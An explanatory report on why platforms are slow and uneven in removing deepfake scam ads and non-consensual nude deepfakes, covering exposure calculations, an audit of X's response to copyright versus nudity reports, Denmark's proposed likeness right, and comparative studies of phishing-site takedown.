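# Why platforms are slow and uneven in removing reported deepfake impersonations

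## How a reported fake comes down, and how exposure is measured

A deepfake, or more exactly a synthetic impersonation, is a video, image or sound recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence, in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. Deepfakes appear in sexual images of people who never posed for them, and in scam ads, which are paid advertisements that lead viewers into a fraud, often with a faked endorsement. Anyone who comes across a deepfake can send the platform a report, which is a notice that a specific item is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The platform may take hours or weeks to remove the fake, or may never remove it, depending largely on the kind of report and on the country and language in which the fake appears.

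### From the purchase of an ad to the victim's payment

In the summer of 2025 Judy Skene, an 86-year-old woman in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a deepfake video ad on Facebook in which Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, seemed to promise that the Bank of Canada would back an investment of C$350. *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (Foran, 2026) reports that Skene clicked the link, signed up and paid. A caller then told her that her money had tripled. Over the next few months she put in everything she had, including C$300,000 from a mortgage on her condominium, while a fake account page showed her balance almost doubling. The calls stopped after her last payment, by which time she had lost about C$900,000.

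The buyer of that ad is unknown, but leaked internal files from two networks of call centres that ran the same kind of fraud show how the trade behind such ads works. Qurium (2025), a digital-security organisation that analysed the files, found that the call centres left the advertising to affiliate marketers, outside firms that earn a fee for each customer they deliver. The call centres owed the fee when a victim made a first deposit, which about 7% of the people who signed up did. The fee was roughly $1,000 per victim, and $1,350 for a Canadian. A typical first deposit was $250, so the call centre lost money on every customer who did not pay again, which explains why the callers were so persistent.

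Reporters could trace most of the chain for one victim, a Spanish architect. According to Financial Mirror's *Cyprus call centre served as hub in fraud ring*, she saw a fake clip of the television host Pablo Motos in October 2023 and then invested. An affiliate marketer based in Sofia received at least €1,000 for her details. Within a month she had lost €400,000.

The advertising is cheap. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) counted 321 ads in the United Kingdom for a sham scheme called Quantum AI, which also ran deepfakes on TikTok, YouTube and X. The ads got up to 1.2 million views on Meta's Facebook and Instagram and cost the scammers between £15,000 and £31,000, or roughly one to three pence a view. At that price, the fee for a single Canadian depositor would pay for some 40,000 views.

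### How an ad differs from an ordinary post

An ordinary post goes live when its author publishes it and spreads as other users share it. An ad buyer instead submits the ad to the platform with a budget and a target audience, which may be defined by age, sex, origin or interests. The platform can inspect the ad before anyone sees it. It also takes the buyer's money, and its software picks which users see the ad.

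Views also build up differently for posts and ads. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook posts around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and found that 90% of engagement with a post came in its first 30 hours. When Facebook began to remove older posts nearly a week after the attack, it prevented less than 1% of the engagement that the researchers predicted those posts would still have drawn. An ad can keep getting views for as long as the buyer pays for them, so a late removal can still prevent many views if the ad has weeks of budget left, but none if the budget has run out.

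Scammers can evade inspection before publication. *Ad fraud on large online platforms* (2024), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes a set of tricks known as cloaking. The scammer's website checks each visitor's browser, internet address and the page they came from. If these suggest a reviewer or a bot, the site displays something harmless, such as a page about business coaching. Everyone else sees the fake investment offer. Scammers also insert an unrelated frame into a video, or hide the real picture inside a larger one and use the platform's cropping tool to show only that part. *Global Scam Machines*, a study by the security company Bitdefender of 310 campaigns on Meta's platforms in February and March 2026, found that the Italian ads carried preview links to real restaurants in Florence but led to the scam when clicked.

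### The path of a report

Someone has to find a fake before a platform can remove it, and targeted ads can stay hidden even from people searching hard for them. Ben Fogle, a British television presenter, learned from parents at his children's school that fake articles showed him endorsing cryptocurrency. He hired a legal team to trace them. According to his account in *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025), the team could not find what other people were seeing because the scammers had targeted particular users, so he had to ask those users for links and screenshots.

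Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of the ads on its platforms, is a partial remedy. But CERT Polska found that new ads, and new versions of old ones, can take up to 24 hours to appear there, while users are already seeing them. Some never appear. If an ad has several versions, the Library may list only a harmless one.

People who find a fake have different ways to report it. An ordinary user picks "Report ad" from a menu. Fogle's lawyers sent Facebook a letter. When a deepfake of Martin Wolf, a *Financial Times* columnist, began promoting an investment group on Instagram in March 2025, a colleague at the newspaper contacted Meta and got the ads taken down after some back and forth. The European Union also has trusted flaggers, bodies whose reports platforms must prioritize under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The menu is the weakest of these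 routes. CERT Polska observes that platforms are slow to handle reports or reject them, "especially when the report comes from a regular user". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam ads with billions of impressions in the EU, lists inadequate reporting tools among Meta's failings.

Platforms receive far too many reports for people to read them all. Software therefore sorts them first, in a step called triage, closing some and passing others to human reviewers, who compare the item with the platform's rules and sometimes with national law. Even repeated reports can fail. A deepfake of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário advertised an online game on Facebook, and Meta left the ad up after more than 50 reports, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight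 celeb deepfake*. Meta's own note on the case, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), confirms that its initial review left the video in place. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that front-line reviewers had no authority to enforce the rule against posing as a famous person to defraud people. A faster queue would therefore not have helped in this case.

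Reporting a fake ad does not always get it removed, and a removal may leave the post and the advertiser's account in place. Polish users told CERT Polska that Meta often closed their reports after seven days with a message that it had not removed the ad. In the Ronaldo case, Meta removed the ad but kept the Facebook post behind it online until the Oversight Board took up the matter, and the video gathered more than 600,000 views. Accounts can stay active because platforms commonly record a violation as a strike and restrict or ban an account only after a set number of strikes. In the Ad Library, CERT Polska found profiles that could still publish new ads although Meta had already ruled that their earlier ones broke its advertising standards.

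Removed content often returns. During the Canadian election campaign of April 2025, *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, tracked a network of Facebook pages that advertised political deepfakes as it grew from just over 40 pages to 83 within a week. On 24 April, Meta had removed 41% of the identified pages in the morning and 55% by the end of the day. Slightly altered versions of the Carney videos kept reappearing for days. A total ban on a website may not stop its owner either. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, a report on ads for apps that undress people in photographs, found that after Meta blocked the ads for one such site, its operator ran 330 more through other pages and accounts.

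### Measuring exposure

Two lengths of time matter here, and they can differ enormously. Removal latency is the time from a report to the removal of the reported item. The exposure window is the whole time the public can see the fake, including the hours before anyone reports it and the hours when its replacements are live. To get from time to people, multiply the views per hour by the hours live and add up the result for every copy:

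exposure = (views per hour × hours live) for the original + the same product for each replacement

The hours live for a single ad are the length of its booking or the time to the first report plus the removal latency, whichever is shorter.

Suppose a scammer books an ad for 24 hours, it draws 2,000 views an hour, and the first report arrives at hour 6. If the platform removes the ad two hours after the report, the ad gets 16,000 views. If the platform takes 24 hours to decide, the decision comes six hours after the booking ended, when the ad has already had all 48,000 views. The platform can still record a removal in its statistics, although it has protected nobody. No deadline for acting on reports could prevent the first 12,000 views, which came before anyone reported the ad.

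*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a year of records from a public EU database in which platforms log their removals. For items the platforms had classed as illegal, it estimated the average time from publication to removal at 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. It left out X, whose data had suspicious patterns. Most platforms, however, report a median of under 24 hours from notice to action. If both sets of figures are right, a large part of the delay comes before any notice, where a removal deadline has no effect. Both sets rely on the platforms' own reports, and the averages hide wide differences by subject. On TikTok, for example, intimate images published without consent stayed up for about 6 days and fraud for 54.

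Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of followers. Removal within nine hours on average cut the spread by 95% or more, removal within a day cut views by only about 60%, and removal after 46 days made no difference. Those percentages do not apply to ads, whose views depend on the buyer's budget rather than on sharing.

Now suppose the scammer places one replacement an hour after the removal, with the same booking and audience, and it again takes six hours for someone to first report it. The table shows the views for the original and the replacement under different rules.

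| Invented case | Original | Replacement | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 24 hours after each report | 48,000 | 48,000 | 96,000 |
| Decision 2 hours after each report | 16,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Decision after 24 hours, then a ban that stops the replacement | 48,000 | 0 | 48,000 |
| Decision after 2 hours, then a ban that stops the replacement | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Check before publication that stops both ads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

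A deadline shortens the time between report and removal, but it applies to each copy separately. Banning the advertiser does not reduce the original ad's views, but it prevents replacements if the scammer has no other account available. Only a check before publication can prevent views that occur before the first report, and a cloaked ad that evades the check still gets those views.

The two-hour deadline does well in the table partly because the scammer gives up after one replacement. Suppose instead that a new ad always appears an hour after the last one is removed. If each ad runs for eight hours, the scammer can run eight ads in three days and get 128,000 views, compared with 144,000 from uninterrupted advertising. The deadline would then prevent only one view in nine, and instant removal on every report would prevent only one in seven. The scammer would not necessarily lose money, because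 each eight-hour run would cost about £200 to £400 at the prices the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found, which is less than an affiliate marketer's usual fee for one depositor.

Martin Wolf had a similar experience. In *Playing 'whack-a-mole' with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* (The Irish Times, 2025), he recounts that Meta took down each ad his newspaper reported, and that for some weeks the problem seemed to be shrinking. Then a colleague searched the Ad Library and found more than 1,700 slightly different ads, which had reached over 970,000 users in the EU alone. That is an average of about 570 users per ad, so removing one would have spared few people. Ten fake accounts had bought them all, about 170 each, and new accounts had appeared after Meta banned some of the old ones.

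A platform can therefore have a high removal rate even when many people see the content. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted at least 11,336 ads for undressing apps that had appeared on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but the ads still reached millions of users.

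## Deepfake nudes reported to X as copyright and as nudity

Whether a platform removes a deepfake can depend on how it is reported. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but after three weeks it had removed none in the nudity group.

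### Ten posting accounts and fifty reports

The researchers used an image generator to make five pictures of women who do not exist. Each picture showed a white woman in her mid-20s to mid-30s, nude from the waist up and with her face visible. The researchers opened ten accounts on X, and each account posted all five pictures over two days with hashtags such as "#porn". The accounts had no profile photo or biography, and each followed 10 to 15 popular accounts about sport, photography, cooking or pets, so that X would have little reason to treat one differently from another.

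The researchers sent the reports from five further accounts, one for each invented woman. They used X's copyright form for images from five of the posting accounts and its private content form for images from the other five. They reported each image separately to make it more likely that different reviewers, or separate runs of the software, would handle the reports. The core message was almost the same on both forms. The sender said that she owned the picture or was the person in it, that she had not consented to its posting, and that X should remove it immediately. The copyright version also included several legal statements, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version in a trial run.

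The team sent the nudity reports 10 to 12 days after posting the images, and the copyright reports 17 to 19 days after. The delay gave X time to find the images on its own, but all 50 were still up when the team reported them. X allows nude pictures of consenting adults, and software cannot tell from a picture whether the woman in it agreed to have it published.

The fastest copyright removal took about 13 hours and the average was 20.3 hours. X seemed to remove images in batches, because pictures of the same woman disappeared within minutes of each other. It also temporarily banned all five accounts that had posted the images reported for copyright, and emailed them about the complaint. The five accounts reported for nudity received no penalty and no message, although X's policy is to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posts such an image.

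The pictures averaged 8.22 views over three weeks, with no likes, reposts or comments, because the accounts were new and had few followers. The audit therefore measures how long removal took, but it cannot measure how much exposure faster removal prevents. Facebook posts about the Capitol attack drew most of their engagement within 30 hours. If a nude image spread that quickly, even the fast route would be slow, because a victim who reported the image immediately would see it removed about two-thirds of the way through that period.

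Removal is slower when a picture has been posted more than once, because the victim must find and report every copy. In a trial run, the researchers posted the same picture twice and reported one copy. X left the other up, even when the same account had posted both.

Because the experiment put sexual images on a public website, the researchers took several precautions. They checked each face with a facial-recognition service and reverse image searches to make sure it matched no real person. They did not promote the posts. They chose X over Reddit because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the images. Their university's ethics board classed the work as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects. The researchers cite this as a sign that such boards offer limited guidance. They judged that 25 extra copyright notices would be a small burden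 for a company that receives more than 150,000 a year.

### Why a copyright notice gets a fast answer

A US platform faces very different legal risks from the two kinds of report. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. For copyright, platforms rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which provides a safe harbour that frees them from liability for users' content if they meet its conditions.

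Section 512 of the US copyright statute limits a platform's liability for infringing posts by its users if the platform meets certain conditions. It must name an agent to receive notices, act once it knows of an infringement, and not profit directly from infringements that it could control. When it receives a valid notice, it must remove or block the item "expeditiously", but the statute sets no specific deadline. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, which may explain why X punished the posting accounts only after copyright reports.

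A platform that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbour for that item, and the copyright owner can then sue the platform as well as the user. The owner still has to prove infringement, but if the work was registered in time, a court can award $750 to $30,000 without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Removing the post costs the platform almost nothing by comparison.

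A valid notice has six parts:

- the signature of the copyright owner or the owner's agent
- the name or a description of the copyrighted work
- the item that infringes it, with enough detail for the platform to find it, usually a web address
- the sender's contact details
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner

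Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement in a notice is liable for the damage it causes.

The user who posted the item can respond with a counter-notice. In it, they state under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake, give their name, address and telephone number, and accept that a US federal court may hear the dispute. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and must restore the item 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant goes to court first. A platform that follows these steps in good faith is not liable to the user for the removal.

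The copyright procedure spares X the hardest part of the decision, because it does not have to establish who took a photograph. It can check that the notice is complete, remove the item and leave the two parties to resolve the dispute. For a nudity report, however, a reviewer has to decide whether the person in the picture consented, because X allows consensual nudity.

At the time of the audit, X also risked little by leaving a nudity report unanswered. No federal law required it to enforce its own rule against non-consensual nudity, and section 230 shielded it from most lawsuits. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan article, lead researcher Li attributes the result to this difference in legal risk: "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." The audit predates a US federal law that has required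 platforms since May 2026 to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report.

The threat of liability probably explains the gap, but the audit can't separate its effect from other causes. Copyright notices are also easier to process than nudity reports, and a company that receives 150,000 of them a year has staff or software to handle them. If ease of processing matters as much as the penalty, a new law on nude images will also need to specify what a complete report contains and protect platforms that act on one, or it won't get images removed as quickly as copyright law does.

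### How far the result carries

Fifty images is a small sample, and it is effectively smaller if X made one decision for each invented woman's batch. In that case, the audit observed five copyright decisions and five nudity decisions, rather than 25 of each. Even so, the difference is unlikely to be luck. If five of the ten decisions had led to removal regardless of the reporting form used, all five would have been copyright decisions only once in 252 times.

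A more serious worry is that X's nudity form required an official identity document and its copyright form did not. An invented woman has no genuine document to show, so X may have set the nudity reports aside for a reason that would not apply to a real victim. X never replied to those reports, so the reason is unknown. The longer legal text in the copyright reports is less of a problem, since a real victim would have to include it too.

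The audit also covers only X, in 2024, two years after Elon Musk bought the platform and loosened its moderation. The complete failure of the nudity reports may be particular to X, since EU removal records show that TikTok removes non-consensual intimate images. The pictures all showed young white women, so the audit did not test whether X treats reports from men or from women of other ethnic groups differently.

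Copyright complaints carry a risk for real victims that did not apply to the invented women. X sends the complaint, including the sender's full name, email and street address, to the user who posted the image. All five posting accounts whose images the researchers reported for copyright received such an email. A woman whose former partner has published nude pictures of her may already be hiding her address from him, and if a stranger made the pictures, he or she can learn from the email where the woman lives.

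Many victims would not find the copyright route, because the menu beside each post on X has no copyright option. They would have to know that a separate form exists and that it applies to them. Hindi quotes Li as saying that even under the new federal law, victims still have to search for the images, document them, report them, keep watching and start again when the pictures reappear on another site.

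### Who owns a deepfake

A copyright notice is only valid if the sender owns the copyright or acts for the owner. The copyright in an ordinary photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. A woman can therefore send a notice when someone else publishes a nude selfie she took, but not when her partner took the picture of her, because he owns the copyright.

Deepfakes complicate this further because copyright does not protect a person's face or voice. If someone feeds a woman's selfie into an undressing app, the result probably still contains much of her photograph, including the pose, lighting and background, so she can argue that it is an unauthorized adaptation of her work. If an app instead pastes her face into a pornographic film, most of what the viewer sees belongs to the film's producer. And if a generator learns her features from dozens of photographs and produces a new scene, it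 may be impossible to identify any one picture that it copied.

The same uncertainty affects scam ads. If a scammer alters a broadcaster's interview footage, the broadcaster may have a good copyright claim against the ad. The politician or presenter in the footage usually does not, because they don't own the recording.

The person who made the deepfake may not own the copyright either. The US Copyright Office has held since 2023 that a picture a machine generates from a text prompt has no human author and therefore no copyright. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that US copyright requires a human author. On that view, probably nobody owned the copyright in the pictures that Li and colleagues reported to X. But the notices claimed an owner, and X, which had no easy way to check the claim, removed all 25 images.

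### Mistaken and abusive notices

X deleted 25 posts based on complaints from five fictitious women. This harmed nobody, because the same research team made the posts and filed the complaints, but someone with worse motives could get a stranger's post deleted the same way.

The largest study of such errors is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. It examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from about 108 million sent over six months, nearly all of them to Google's web search by automated systems. In 4.2% of the sample, the item targeted for removal was plainly not the work in question, which would amount to about 4.5 million wrong requests in the full set. In 28.4%, there were clear questions about the request's validity, for example because the use might have been lawful. The requests came from entertainment companies'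 software looking for pirated films and music, so the figures may not hold for individuals who report pictures of themselves. But they show how many doubtful claims pass through a system that rewards quick removal.

Some senders deliberately abuse the procedure. In 2003 Diebold, a maker of voting machines, sent copyright notices to remove leaked internal emails about flaws in its machines from the internet. A federal court in California ruled the following year that the company had knowingly misrepresented its rights. In 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, alleging that they had used dozens of accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to competitors.

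Restoring an item wrongly removed for copyright takes far longer than removing it. In June 2007 the music company Universal had YouTube take down a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, objected within days, but the video did not return until mid-July. Even with a perfect counter-notice, an item stays offline for at least 10 business days, or two weeks, about 16 times as long as X took on average to remove an image in the audit. Platforms also told Urban and her co-authors that users rarely send counter-notices. Anonymous posters have a strong reason not to, because they must give their name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction.

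How much this matters depends on the content. Wrongly removing a nude picture takes it offline for two weeks, while wrongly leaving one up may do lasting harm to the woman in it, so it is easy to defend accepting many errors for the sake of speed. The case is weaker for a video that mocks a prime minister during an election campaign, because voters may never see it if it is offline for two weeks. Li, who favours legal pressure on platforms, told Hindi that mandatory fast removal "risks creating collateral damage".

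### Denmark's proposed right in one's own face and voice

Denmark's government wants to solve the ownership problem by giving everyone a right to their own likeness under the Copyright Act. Someone who found a realistic deepfake of herself could then report it as illegal because it imitates her without her consent, even if she did not own any photograph.

*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), by the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, describes the two parts of the proposal. The first would make it illegal to publish realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as appearance or voice, without their consent. The second would protect performers and artists against unauthorized digital imitations of their performances. A singer could therefore object to a synthetic version of her concert as well as to a fake of her face.

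The right to one's likeness has an exception for satire, parody, caricature, pastiche and criticism of society or people in power. The exception would not cover an imitation that amounts to misinformation and could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Platforms would have to apply this test to each report, which is much harder than checking whether a copyright notice has a signature. Reviewers might disagree, for example, about whether a deepfake of a politician making an absurd promise is a joke or dangerous misinformation.

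Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, concedes that the line will be hard to draw and says the courts must draw it, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone turned a photograph from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found it deeply intrusive even though it may have carried a satire label. She also mentions Karsten Hønge, a politician from another party, whose likeness appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

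The law is late. A broad group of parties agreed on it in June 2025, and the government then sent a draft to the European Commission, as EU countries must with certain technical rules. The Commission returned comments on 3 February 2026. The draft set a start date of 1 July 2026, but Stampe introduced the bill in parliament only on 8 October. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the satire exception and its limit. Stampe hopes the law will take effect at the new year.

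The Danish right would speed up removal only indirectly, through the EU's Digital Services Act. Once Danish law makes an imitation illegal, anyone can report it to a platform as illegal content. According to a summary of the 2025 agreement by Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, the Danish regulator and the European Commission can fine platforms that fail to meet their duties under the Act, for instance by not responding to such a report. The threat of fines is a form of the legal pressure that X's nudity rule lacked in 2024, but it comes from regulators, whereas the DMCA lets the individual copyright owner sue.

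Critics doubt that copyright is the right place for Denmark's deepfake law. Professor Bernt Hugenholtz called the plan the "right idea, wrong legal framework", an objection taken up in a question to the minister in October 2025 (Folketinget, *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, 2025). Copyright traditionally helps creative work to circulate, because owners license it for money, whereas the Danish law is meant to stop deepfakes from circulating. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that some experts expect the copyright approach to add little to existing laws and would prefer better enforcement.

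That criticism is strongest for the fakes that do the most measurable damage. Scam ads are already illegal as fraud, and an EU directive on violence against women already addresses sexual deepfakes. The Danish right makes either kind simpler to report, since the person reporting need only show that the video depicts her and that she did not agree to it. The right would change more for fakes that are neither fraudulent nor sexual, such as the posts about Greenland, because the person shown may otherwise have no clear legal claim.

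The rules would also apply only in Denmark, as Kulturministeriet acknowledges, so a platform could block a fake for Danish users and leave it visible everywhere else. If a Danish woman successfully reported a video, her relatives in Sweden could still watch it.

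## How the speed of phishing takedown depends on who pursues it

Copyright law gave X a reason to remove images quickly, but some harmful content comes down quickly without a similar law. Phishing websites imitate banks and other companies to trick visitors into entering passwords and card details. In 2008 no country had a law that specified what a report of a phishing site must contain or what happened to a web host that ignored one. But hosts removed many of these sites within hours because the imitated companies paid people to find and report them.

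### How long phishing sites stay up

In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), the University of Cambridge computer scientists Moore and Clayton timed the removal of phishing sites reported to PhishTank, a public database whose volunteers check suspected phishing sites. Their program visited each site twice an hour, so they could date most removals to within about half an hour. Phishers almost never changed a page once it was up, so the researchers counted any change as a removal. If a site stopped responding, the program kept trying for at least 48 hours in case the fault was temporary.

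The removal times start from the first report of a site to PhishTank, so they leave out the time before anyone noticed it. They also leave out the many sites that had already vanished by the program's first visit, which makes removal look slower than it was.

Over eight weeks the researchers tracked 1,695 ordinary phishing sites. The mean lifetime was 62 hours and the median was 20, and 57% of the sites were gone within a day. The mean is higher because a minority of sites survived for weeks, one of them for more than 17.

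The lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. If μ is the mean of those logarithms and σ their standard deviation, then:

median = e^μ and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The fitted values, μ = 3.01 and σ = 1.47, give a median removal time of 20 hours and a mean of 60 hours. If every site took about the same time to remove, σ would be close to zero and the median and mean would be almost equal. Moore and Clayton suggest that removal times vary widely because removal depends on several independent conditions. For example, someone has to detect the site, and its host has to know how to deal with phishing. The Italian free host alice.it did not remove any of the phishing sites that appeared on it in April 2007 until early May, but removed sites much faster after that.

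### The sites that a company misses

A second study, *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008), found a simpler reason why some sites last so long: the imitated company did not know about them. The study covered 395 phishing sites on free web hosting that imitated two brands of one e-commerce company in January 2008. The company had 240 of them on its list. Those lasted 4.3 hours on average, and most were gone before the researchers could visit them. The 155 sites that the company had missed lasted 115 hours on average. They made up 39% of the sites but about 95% of the total hours online.

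The hours that missed sites stay online may overstate the harm those sites do. A phishing site needs spam emails to bring in visitors, so a site advertised in few emails is harder for the company to notice and less likely to deceive anyone.

Many banks hire specialist firms to get phishing sites removed. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Clayton wrote that these firms reckoned they removed sites within a few hours, but he and Moore had measured average lifetimes of a few days. The firms did not share their lists of sites, so a firm could miss a site imitating its own client even after a competitor had found it. Such a site lasted about five days longer if the client's firm never learned of it, and two days longer on average if the firm learned of it late. Moore and Clayton used a rough model to estimate that the failure to share lists put an extra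 $326 million a year at risk. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore explained their proposal that firms give competitors their raw, unchecked lists, so that each could pick out the sites imitating its own clients.

### Sites that nobody is paid to remove

Phishers who have stolen a password still need to get the money out of the account. They often use money mules, people who pass on stolen money for a commission, sometimes believing the job is real. Websites for invented or imitated companies advertise these jobs. Moore and Clayton compared how long these websites and other illegal sites stayed online.

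| Type of site | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free hosting, known to the company | The imitated company | 240 | 4.3 hours | 0 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 hours | 24.5 hours |
| Mule recruitment | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 hours | 188 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and national police | 2,585 | 719 hours | 288 hours |
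| Online pharmacies | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours |

A bank that removes a phishing site protects its own customers and reputation, so the expense is easy to justify. A mule-recruitment site helps criminals launder money from many banks. No bank paid to remove these sites, because doing so might mainly have helped its competitors. Volunteers did the work instead, but they gave it little priority because they regarded the mules as partly to blame.

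One case comes close to a natural experiment. On 7 and 8 October 2007, seven sites recruiting money mules appeared under the name of a real business, the Draper Investment Company. All seven disappeared at about noon on 9 October, after an average of 40 hours, apparently because the company had acted. About a week later, sites with the same design appeared under the name of Cronos Investment, which did not exist, so there was no real company to object. Those sites lasted an average of 214 hours.

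Most of the real companies imitated by mule-recruitment sites only posted a warning on their own website. Sites using the name of one such company, Lux Capital, lasted 30 days on average. These companies had less reason than banks to pursue the sites because the stolen money came from bank customers.

Technical evasion explains less of the delay than who pursues the takedown. Some phishers and pharmacy operators used fast-flux hosting, in which a web address points to a constantly changing set of hijacked computers. Phishing sites hosted this way lasted 96 hours on average, and pharmacy sites hosted the same way lasted 14 times as long.

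A strict law is not enough to ensure fast removal either. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet the sites hosting them lasted a month on average. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for such images, contacted hosts in the UK directly and expected removal within two days. For sites abroad, it notified the local police or a local hotline. It told the researchers that it was "not permitted or authorised" to send removal notices to anyone outside the UK. Banks and their takedown firms wrote directly to hosts in any country.

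Moore and Clayton concluded that the incentives of the person requesting removal matter more than anything else, including legal penalties. That seems to conflict with the audit of X, where almost identical requests succeeded as copyright complaints and failed as nudity reports. The results may differ because by 2008 most hosts recognized phishing sites as criminal and had little reason to keep them, so they only needed someone to tell them about the sites. In 2003, when phishing was new, complaints that a site infringed the bank's intellectual property, for instance by copying its logo, had often worked better. Legal pressure therefore seems to matter most when the recipient has a reason to hesitate.

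### How quickly phishing catches its victims

CERT Polska argues for faster action on scam ads by saying that over half of phishing victims give away their data within the first hour and that an average phishing campaign lasts 21 hours from first to last victim. It names no source for either figure, and they appear to come from two studies about a decade apart.

The 21-hour figure matches the finding in *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers worked with a large financial company whose customers phishers often targeted. Many phishing pages load logos or other files from the real company's servers, or send victims to its real website afterwards, and both leave traces in the company's logs. The researchers analysed the logs from October 2018 to September 2019, which contained about 4.8 million visits to phishing pages by known customers. They built the timeline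 from visits by customers whose accounts later showed a break-in or a fraudulent payment. On average, the first of these victims arrived almost nine hours before anti-phishing organizations detected the site, and the last about 12 hours after. By the time of detection, 63% of the victims had visited.

Some attacks lasted much longer than the average, including one that went on for almost nine months. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of the known customers' visits. The method could detect only about 39% of the known web hosts used to imitate the company.

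The first-hour figure is not in that study and probably comes from research by the security company Trusteer. Silicon Republic's *Half of phishing attack victims’ credentials stole in first hour* (2010) reported Trusteer's finding that criminals collected half of their victims' login details within 60 minutes of the phishing email's arrival. The share rose to more than 80% after five hours and 90% after ten, according to iTnews' *First hour of a phishing campaign the most effective*, and Trusteer's technology chief, Amit Klein, argued that blocking a site after five to ten hours was almost pointless.

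Moore and Clayton had found more benefit in late removal. They estimated from visitor statistics for 20 sites that a phishing site deceived about 18 people if it was removed within a day of the first report, and eight more for each further day it stayed up. The sample is small, but the estimate suggests that removing a site even on the third day protects some people.

In more recent data, most phishing sites disappear quickly once they are detected. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes over five months. The median lifetime after detection was 5.5 hours, compared with 20 hours in 2007, but the mean was 54 hours. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different lists of sites, and some phishers may have taken down their own pages. Lee and colleagues also caution that the data behind the 21-hour figure covered only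 attacks on PayPal users. If that timeline holds more widely, most victims visit a site before it is detected and the 5.5 hours begin.

### What carries over to deepfake ads

Banks and celebrities can pay someone to search for fakes, as Ben Fogle did when he hired lawyers, but many of the people shown in scam ads cannot. CERT Polska found the likenesses of more than 139 public figures in ads on Meta's platforms, including doctors, journalists, politicians and athletes. In 2024, ads for miracle medicines most often showed doctors appearing to endorse the product and journalists appearing to report on it. A local doctor or newsreader has a strong reason to want such an ad removed, especially since some victims blame the person whose face they saw, but usually has no fraud department or budget for a takedown firm. The viewers who lose money are scattered and often learn of the fraud only after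 they have paid.

Shared lists could help people who cannot pay for monitoring. CERT Polska keeps a public list of dangerous websites, which Polish telecom operators block, and adds more than 250 sites a day. A click on an ad often passes through a tracking link before it reaches the advertiser's page. CERT Polska suggests that these links should not forward users to listed sites, and that platforms should automatically block ads that lead to them. This would protect viewers whether the ad showed a film star or a family doctor, although a scammer could still use a new web address until someone listed it.

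The phishing timelines apply less well to ads. Spammers can send a whole batch of emails at once, so on Trusteer's figures, removing a phishing site two hours after the emails arrive saves fewer than half of the potential victims. An ad keeps drawing views until its booking ends, so removing it just as quickly can achieve more, but this does not help people who have already given the scammers their phone number.

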